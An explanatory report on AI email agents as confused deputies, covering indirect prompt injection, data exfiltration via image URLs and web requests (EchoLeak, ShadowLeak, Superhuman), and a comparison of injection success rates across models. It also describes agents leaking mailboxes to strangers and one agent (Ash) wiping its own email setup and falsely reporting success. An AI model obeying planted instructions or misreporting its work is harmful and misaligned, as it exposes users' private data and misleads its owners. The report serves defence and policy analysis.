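# When an Email Agent Is Tricked into Leaking Data: Confused-Deputy Failures and Who Is Liable

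## How does an agent that reads and sends email become a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term dates from 1988, and for decades it described faults in compilers, web browsers and file servers. Security researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose steps and carry them out with tools. An agent connected to a mailbox can search years of correspondence and send messages in the account holder's name, and anyone who knows the address can send it text to read. If the agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, private data can leave the account without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

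Leaks of this kind are hard for the law to handle because the loss may fall on people and companies who set up the agent and meant no harm. Lawyers already used the word "agent" for a person who acts for another, here called a "legal agent". Whether the rules for legal agents also apply to software is disputed.

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

The original example is a "nearly true story" in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used and kept those statistics in a system directory called SYSX. To let it write there, the staff gave it a permission called a "home files license",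 which covered every file in SYSX, including (SYSX)BILL, where the company kept its billing records.

A customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

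No component had malfunctioned, and Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until the staff granted the licence for a purpose unrelated to debugging.

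The problem was that the compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer who ran it and authority from Tymshare's licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The customer supplied the file's name, the licence supplied the permission to use it, and the operating system combined the two. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A customer could then give the compiler access only to files the customer already had the right to write to, and the compiler could not open a file from its name alone.

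### The loop, and the single stream of text

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an AI agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An email agent can work in much the same way with different tools.

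The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular inputs. The software, not the model, runs the tool, then appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that one user request could set off hundreds of tool calls.

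Suppose an agent can search a mailbox, open messages and send email. The user types a one-sentence request. The agent adds the text of every message it opens to the prompt containing that request, and the model generates the next step from the whole prompt.

Developers label each item in the prompt with a role, such as system, developer or user, to indicate how much weight the model should give it. But the model processes the prompt as one sequence of tokens, or small units of text, and the role labels are only more tokens in that sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

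*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives some direct evidence that the style of a text can outweigh its role label inside a model. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in five different role labels, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded it. Since each passage was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% when they removed the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as coming from the user. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion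 to 70% where it measured the most.

The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so this part of the evidence cannot come from the closed models behind many commercial assistants. It does explain why labelling an email as outside content helps less than one would expect. A model can treat a passage that reads like a user's request as if the user had written it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

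Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands in a form field and the database runs them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms by who injects the text. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user is the attacker and enters the text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page, a document or an email that sets off a leak, and the main user is often the victim.

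People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to produce output that its maker has forbidden. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection, because they don't think it matters to them if a chatbot embarrasses its vendor by giving out a dangerous recipe. But prompt injection can leak data from their own customers' mailboxes, which plainly should concern them.

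Email is a particularly hard case because ordinary correspondence consists largely of requests, so an instruction inside an email is not in itself an attack. A client who asks for a copy of last year's tax return has put an instruction into the data the agent reads, and the accountant may well want the agent to act on it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the attack by its context. An indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. Applying these definitions to a running agent requires knowing which text caused an action and where that text came from. The paper treats procedures that could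 determine this as theoretical ideals and does not assume that real agents have perfect versions of them.

### Three conditions for a leak

An injected instruction can breach confidentiality only if the agent has something to leak and a way to leak it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can send the private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content.

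A mail agent that can read and send has private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel through one connection. The mailbox holds the private data, often including password-reset links from other services. It also holds untrusted content, because strangers can write to it. Sending email is an outbound channel, meaning a route by which the agent can pass data outside. Removing the ability to send may not prevent leaks, because, as Willison points out, a tool can also carry data out when it makes a web request, loads an image from an outside server or offers a link for the user to click.

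The conditions make a leak possible but not certain. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so each attempt has some probability of success, which depends on the model and the attacker's wording. The conditions apply only to leaks. An agent that can delete files or change records can do damage on a stranger's instructions even without an outbound channel.

### How far the comparison with the compiler holds

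At the moment of the leak, the email case closely resembles SYSX, because one party supplies the name (here, the stranger's choice of destination) and another supplies the permission (the user's grant to send from the account). The mail server accepts the message because the request comes from an authorised program. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the same parallel, noting that the attacker never interacts with the model directly and that the agent uses its own privileges to do what the attacker could not.

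Some modern toolkits for building agents have an inadequate check like Tymshare's. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools the model can call, but none requires a check that the specific values in a call, such as the account or recipient, are authorised. In a test with a simulated merchant system, LangChain's standard code carried out a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, because the tool existed and the account number had a valid format. Developers who rely on these defaults leave their agents with the same weakness as Tymshare's system, though they can add a stricter check.

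Hardy's remark about correct code going wrong also applies to email agents. A program that summarises text can do little harm by itself, but the same program with the same instructions becomes a hazard once somebody connects it to a mailbox with permission to send.

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also supplied the dangerous file name. With a mail agent, however, the person who makes the request is innocent and often the victim, and the dangerous text comes from someone who never uses the agent. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ambiguity is now about what the master intended, rather than which master the program is serving as in the classical cases, because the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request from instructions in the material it fetches to fulfill that request.

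The most important difference for prevention is that the compiler received a file name in a fixed argument, which a programmer could check against the customer's permissions, while a stranger's email is prose that an attacker can reword without limit. The agent's tool request does have a recipient field, which software can check against a list. This works well when the list is short, as with a merchant that has one payout account. But an accountancy firm writes to new addresses all the time, and whether a particular message is proper depends on what somebody at the firm wanted, which may be expressed only in a sentence like "summarise today's mail".

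Specialists disagree about how permanent this problem is. NIST likens the missing separation between data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent by passing data to the database in a form it can't run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C calls that comparison dangerous because a database treats commands and data differently, which lets programmers enforce the separation, while a language model only predicts the next token. On this view, the model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and whoever builds on one can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but may never remove the risk.

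*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* is less consistent. It calls the problem unsolvable, but also says nobody knows whether a model could be immune while trusted commands and untrusted text share one channel. The narrower claim that no current model offers a dependable boundary between the two is better supported, and it is enough for the legal questions. The essay also draws a comparison with a human deputy. If a drive-through customer orders a burger and the contents of the cash drawer, the worker will not hand over the cash, because the worker knows who is asking and what the job allows. People do fall for frauds, as the essay notes, but usually for more elaborate ones.

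### The parties, and a case

An agent usually involves several parties. The model provider trains the underlying model and gives others access to it, commonly through a paid API. The developer builds the agent from that model, a set of instructions and some tools. The deployer supplies the agent to its staff or customers. The user is the person or organisation whose account and data the agent works with. One company can have more than one of these roles. A large technology firm may be both model provider and developer, and an employer that gives its staff an assistant for the company's mailbox is both deployer and user. The data subject, the person whom the leaked data is about, often has no contract with any of the others.

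In an invented case, an accountancy firm connects its mailbox to an assistant made by a small software company, which runs the assistant on a model provider's paid API. The firm is the user, and the software company is the developer. Someone at the firm asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. One of the new messages, from a stranger, contains text hidden from human readers, which the assistant adds to the model's prompt along with everything else. The model then stops summarising and requests a search of the mailbox for tax records, followed by a message to an outside address with the results attached. The developer's software carries out both requests, and the mail server accepts the message as it would any other from the firm. The message exposes the tax records of 2,000 clients, and the loss comes to $400,000, or $200 a client.

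The leak depended on all three businesses. The firm held the records and gave the assistant access to the mailbox. The developer had the assistant read and send email in the same loop and let the message go out. The provider's model followed a stranger's text as if the user had written it. These facts don't settle who was at fault. The clients, who are the data subjects, have a contract with the firm but not with the developer or the provider.

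The law can respond to such a leak with compensation, a regulatory fine or criminal punishment, which are easy to confuse. A responsible party pays compensation to those who suffered the loss, usually after a civil claim or a settlement, and the amount normally depends on the size of the loss. A regulatory fine goes to the state and does not itself repay the clients. A regulator can often impose one when a rule is broken, even if nobody can prove a loss. Criminal punishment follows a prosecution and, for most serious offences, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted with a guilty state of mind. That description fits the stranger who wrote the hidden text much better than it fits a firm, developer or provider that was careless at worst. One leak can lead to all three, and a criminal court can sometimes order an offender to repay the victims as part of the sentence. The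 $400,000 is compensation, and any fine on the firm would be additional.

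## Which leaks have been demonstrated, and which have had victims?

The accountancy firm's leak is invented, but security researchers have made real assistants disclose emails in much the same way. Criminals have also begun sending emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, though publicly confirmed cases of these emails working are hard to find. The clearest victims so far lost control of their Instagram accounts because strangers asked Meta's support chatbot for access, without using hidden text.

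The evidence comes in four grades. The first is a laboratory demonstration, in which researchers trick an agent they set up themselves, proving that a leak is possible under those conditions. A flaw that a company has patched is stronger evidence, because the researchers tricked a product that customers were already using. The third grade is an attack in the wild, which shows that criminals are trying. The fourth is a confirmed loss to victims, which compensation normally requires.

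### Agents that researchers tricked in the laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and a command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also write to it.

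One researcher accused Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, of a breach of privacy and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a table of every email since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. After a further request, it supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted a US Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number directly, but when the stranger asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis supplied them unredacted. The refusal seems to have depended on the wording of the request, when it should have depended on whether the stranger had a right to the mailbox.

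In both cases the misused permission was access to the mailbox, and the data leaked through chat messages. The laboratory was in effect the agents' developer, deployer and user, while outside companies provided the models. The attackers could talk to the agents directly, so they did not need hidden text.

Ash also did damage without leaking anything. Someone other than its owner had emailed it a secret and pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own local email setup and reported success. The message was still in the provider's online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall Ash's email by hand.

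Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate failure rates, so their results show only that these failures can happen. Their agents were early prototypes with unusually broad permissions. Some attacks failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge emails. There was no vendor's product to patch, and the team offers the study as an early warning.

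The test in Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) is closer to ordinary office work. Varonis, a data security company, connected an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy to a Gmail inbox filled with mock business records, and ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It tried each attack under two versions of the agent's instructions. The generic version covered only productivity, while the strict version also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify a sender's identity before acting on a request.

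In the first attack, someone posing as Dan, the team leader, emailed from an outside Gmail address, claiming to need access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox, found cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins, and sent them to the sender. In the second, the sender casually asked for the week's customer export, claiming to be working from home. Pinchy sent a file on 247 customers, with contact details, contract dates and data on about $1.28 million in monthly revenue. Both attacks succeeded under the strict instructions as well as the generic ones.

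Pinchy did better against technically elaborate fraud. When a malicious application asked for access to a Google account, the agent investigated and stopped before granting access. Its generic version clicked the link to a fake gift-card page and entered made-up credentials before identifying the fraud, while the strict version blocked the page immediately. The agent was good at judging suspicious websites but poor at checking whether someone claiming to be Dan really was.

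Varonis calls these attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from indirect prompt injection because the emails were plausible requests with no hidden commands, though it concedes that the boundary is unclear. Under the definition from Siu and colleagues in the previous section, both successful attacks would count as indirect injection, since the agent obeyed a source with no authority and did nothing useful for its user. The distinction still matters for defence because a filter that searches for hidden text would not flag Dan's email.

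Nobody lost anything, because the data was mock. Varonis's recommendations include requiring human approval before an agent writes to a new address and narrowing the agent's data access when an outside email has triggered the task. Varonis sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it also published the attacks that failed.

### Flaws that companies patched

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails, files and chats. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed it in June 2025, and Microsoft listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along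 with genuine documents and followed the instructions, placing private material from the documents in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the material out when it tried to load the image.

Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, and Aim's researchers found a way past each. One filter looked for injected instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as if addressing a human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed links written in one format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but those included some Microsoft services. One of these services would fetch an outside address at anyone's request, which arguably made it a second confused deputy.

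Microsoft was the developer, and the organisation that bought Copilot was both deployer and user. The attack misused Copilot's access to everything the employee could read, and did not require permission to send email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected.

ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, is the closest match to the accountancy firm's case. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles reports by browsing the web and reading connected accounts. OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its model provider. In Radware's demonstration, a user connected a Gmail account and asked the agent to go through the day's mail. One email contained invisible instructions, which led the agent to take an employee's name and address from another email and open a URL containing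 them, sending the details to whoever ran the site. Radware had reported the flaw to OpenAI in June, and OpenAI fixed it before the disclosure.

EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser, while ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers. A firm that monitored its own computers and network would therefore have seen nothing unusual during a ShadowLeak attack. If the accountancy firm's assistant also ran on someone else's servers and leaked by web request, the firm might learn of the loss only when a client's tax details turned up elsewhere.

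A third flaw affected Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how, when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in a stranger's message could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. This worked because Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, where a form will store data included in a web address. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

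In both EchoLeak and the Superhuman flaw, the company had restricted where images could come from, but an approved domain would relay or store data for outsiders. This weakness has little to do with language models. Restricting an agent to reputable domains gives less protection than it appears to if outsiders can use services on those domains.

None of these three flaws has a publicly known victim. That is only somewhat reassuring, because victims of a silent leak have little reason to look for one, and a patch does not show whether somebody found the flaw earlier.

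### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

In October 2026, two email security companies described criminal campaigns that used messages that each addressed both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. As reported, neither campaign tried to make an assistant leak the contents of a mailbox.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Barracuda's analysis of the first of these attacks. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. Hidden text could make an assistant's summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked it. The attack depended on the user trusting the summary and opening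 the attachment, so the assistant did not need permission to send email.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no successful use of the hidden text. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. That attack also needed an employee to act on the summary.

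Sublime Security observed the second campaign on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers and made to look as though they came from the company's own chief executive or a co-founder. The emails contained invisible instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attack would have misused the agent's permission to forward mail. The message would have stayed inside the company, where staff who handle payments might have trusted it more because it came from a colleague's account.

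It is not known whether any agent obeyed. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged it as an injection and advised reporting it. Trent does not mention any model forwarding the invoice or any company paying it. There was no single faulty product to repair, so the response, as with Barracuda's campaign, was detection and advice, such as removing invisible characters before a model reads the email.

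Attacks on assistants also appear to be a small share of criminals' prompt injections. In June, Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) that almost all the injections the company had been seeing in the wild tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. In *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, Sublime uses "indirect" only for attacks on security tools and calls an email that manipulates an assistant "direct", whereas NIST would call both indirect. Counts of "indirect" attacks from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

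Steve Wilson, a security specialist interviewed by ReversingLabs, saw signs that attackers were experimenting with the method and that underground sellers were offering tools for it, but he had found no evidence that criminals were using it regularly or at scale against email users. The two October campaigns are consistent with his view, since criminals tried the method in both but there is no evidence from either that they profited.

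### Strangers who asked Meta's chatbot for accounts

Meta's Instagram case has confirmed victims, and the attack was simpler than any described above. In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including help with password resets. The company promoted the assistant as a protection against account takeovers, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

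Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attack based on a video the hackers released. The attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the target's home town, began a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. The Decoder adds that when Meta's system required a video selfie, attackers reportedly used an AI video generator to make one from the victim's public photos.

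Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others took short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums. The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, in a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. This Week in Security, citing Meta's notice, reports that the hijackers could obtain contact details and dates of birth and read direct messages. They could also reach linked accounts.

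Meta developed the assistant and supplied it to the public. The account holders count as the users here because the assistant was working with their accounts, although they took no part in the conversation. They were also data subjects. The attackers misused the assistant's permission to attach an email address to an account and start a password reset. They could then log in and read the private data themselves, so no agent had to send it anywhere.

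This was a confused-deputy failure without indirect injection. The attackers typed their request into the chat and planted nothing in material that the assistant would read later. In this respect the case is closer to Tymshare's compiler than to an email agent. The Decoder calls the attack at its core a prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, replies in effect that it hardly qualifies, because Meta had connected a chatbot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. Willison's description fits the evidence better, because the reported requests asked for a service the assistant could perform, on somebody else's account, and contained no trick to override its instructions.

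Meta's own explanation also points to a fault in ordinary software. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system". The Executive Brief's *Meta says a bug in its AI chatbot* reports that, according to the Maine notice, the support tool worked as intended and a separate piece of code failed to verify the email address for the reset. If so, a conventional check, such as requiring confirmation from the address already on file, could have stopped the attack even if the model accepted every false claim it was given. The case is therefore good evidence that confused deputies cause real losses, but weaker evidence about flaws like EchoLeak, where the model treated a document's text as an instruction.

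Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a texted code, stopped the hijackers. The Decoder reported in the first days that they bypassed it entirely. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts with a second factor. Meta's count of hacked accounts is only weak evidence for their version. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the company counted accounts that had no second factor, had a password reset through the tool and had probably been accessed by hackers. The count would therefore leave out any protected accounts that were hijacked. A second factor probably did block the method in the video, and the claim of a complete bypass lacks comparable support.

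The total of 20,225 is also uncertain. Meta told Maine that the true number could be smaller because the accounts' rightful owners may have requested some of the resets. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all 20,225 in the United States, but the figure may well include people in other countries. Meta reported 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, about 20 per million residents, and that rate would give roughly 7,000 nationwide.

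The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links that attackers had obtained and made affected users choose new passwords. The timing could matter in a dispute. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the vulnerability. It also repeats a claim by the blog The CyberSec Guru that hackers had discussed the method on Telegram since late March, some weeks before the start date in Maine's listing. An earlier warning that Meta missed would help a claimant who alleges carelessness, but a blog's report of Telegram messages is weak evidence of one.

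Meta at first objected to the term "data breach", arguing that nobody had broken into its systems. On 5 June it nevertheless notified attorneys general in several states, including Maine, Vermont and Nebraska, under the incident-reporting procedures covered in a later section. Such a notice does not mean that a regulator has opened an inquiry. Class Action U's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* is an advertisement inviting affected users to contact lawyers about a possible class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. It identifies no filed case. None of these reports describes a lawsuit, fine or settlement, so they offer no ruling yet on who must pay for the best-documented losses from a deceived AI agent.

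## How often do injections succeed, and who could have stopped them?

The best current models resist nearly all the known injections that testers try on them, but attackers who can practise against a model get through much more often. Both facts matter for liability, which often depends on how likely a leak was and what each party could have done about it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants under stated test conditions. For one current model, the rate ranges from 0% to 57%, depending on the task, the attacker and the safeguards.

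### The latest figures

That model is Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 1 September, illustrates the danger with a case much like the accountancy firm's, in which the agent forwards a month of internal messages. Several of the tests use attacks or software from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to hijack AI agents. The results follow.

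| Task | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use, 37 scenarios | Fixed set from past competitions | 1 | 0.1% | not reported |
| The same | The same | 15 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
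| The same 40 scenarios | Stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |

The safeguards are probes, which inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

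The category nearest to email is tool use, where the agent calls functions such as "search" and "send". Fable 5.1's attack success rate there was 0.0% within 15 attempts, which is reassuring for a firm with a mail assistant, but the attacks came from a fixed set. Anthropic used its trained attackers only on coding and computer use, so the figures don't measure how well a mail agent would resist someone who had practised on it.

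OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, so about one attempt in 500 succeeded. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. These attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI also uses to train the model, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, with OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

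Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from a very similar Gray Swan collection and probably reflects a real advantage over Astra on those attacks. The size of the gap is less certain because the attack sets and safeguards differed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, about the earlier model, that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use.

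The available figures for Google's Gemini 4 come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in practice. With five attempts per test, the attack success rate was 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November. The margins of error are three to four percentage points, so the order of the three is uncertain. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high numbers and presents the benchmark as the hardest available. Its most useful result may be the range, from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, which means a developer's choice of model greatly affects how often injections succeed.

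Government testers have found weaknesses in every model they helped examine, though their published numbers are older. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, reported that models from China's DeepSeek remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also helped design a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026) reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once. The competition also tested whether attackers could do this without the user noticing, which would leave the user no chance to intervene.

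### Why a low rate can mislead

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If p is 0.1%, it is about 10%. Email costs almost nothing to send, so a stranger can easily make 100 attempts, although someone at the firm may notice that many strange messages.

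Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation, and it can be far off. With probes on, 2.05% of the first coding attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke 18. An older result is even further from the formula. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer screen without safeguards. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the test took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

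The reason is that a given attacker's methods all fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that one firm in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. Even a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen firm would then have only a 1% chance of any success. The formula will therefore usually overstate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying similar attacks on the same target.

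Attackers who learn from failure succeed more often. In tests that NIST published in January 2025, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but success rates rose sharply once the testers developed new attacks for that model. In the same tests, according to the software company Weights & Biases, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Both models and attackers have changed since then, but test results still depend on how good the attacker is. On the 40 coding scenarios, a better attacker raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87% with no change to the model.

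Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This seems right for an agent a company has built for itself, but it is less convincing for a product on general sale. An attacker could subscribe to the same assistant as the accountancy firm, connect it to their own mailbox and practise in private, so the first malicious message the firm received could be one that works.

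An attacker can also send one message to many firms. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email to 10,000 inboxes would cause ten leaks on average, whether or not the successes are independent. If the inboxes use the same assistant, though, the successes may cluster, with most campaigns causing no leaks and a few causing many. A risk that looks negligible to a single accountancy firm can be a near certainty for the developer or model provider, whose customers receive all 10,000 messages.

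### What the model provider can do

Only the provider can train the model in a closed commercial system. OpenAI has GPT-Red attack a model during training and rewards the model for resisting, while trying to preserve its ability to complete legitimate tasks. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that Astra improved against more than the attacks OpenAI generates itself.

Providers can also add detection around the model. Anthropic's probes cut the success rate of the stronger coding attacker from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once. In the browsing test, the probes and the action classifier together stopped all 1,100 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with that result.

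Safeguards can interfere with one another. When a separate classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves dangerous hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the classifier may have diverted the requests with the most forceful attacks, and Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

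The accountancy firm's developer could not assume it had all these protections. Anthropic describes running the probes in many of its own products, but this developer used a provider's API. After the leak, two of the first facts to establish would be whether detection was available through that API and whether the developer had to switch it on.

Training and detection may never remove the problem entirely, as David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in a post about defending its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The 2026 results show that providers can reduce the success rate by a large factor, but they don't show that any model always resists. Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. A developer therefore has good reason to design the agent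 so that a successful injection can do little damage.

### What the developer can do

The most fully developed design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It assumes that text from strangers will sometimes mislead the model, and it structures the software so that such text cannot add a new action.

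CaMeL divides the work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner sees the user's request and the list of tools, but never the contents of an email. It writes the steps as a short program. The reader can extract information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes data between the steps.

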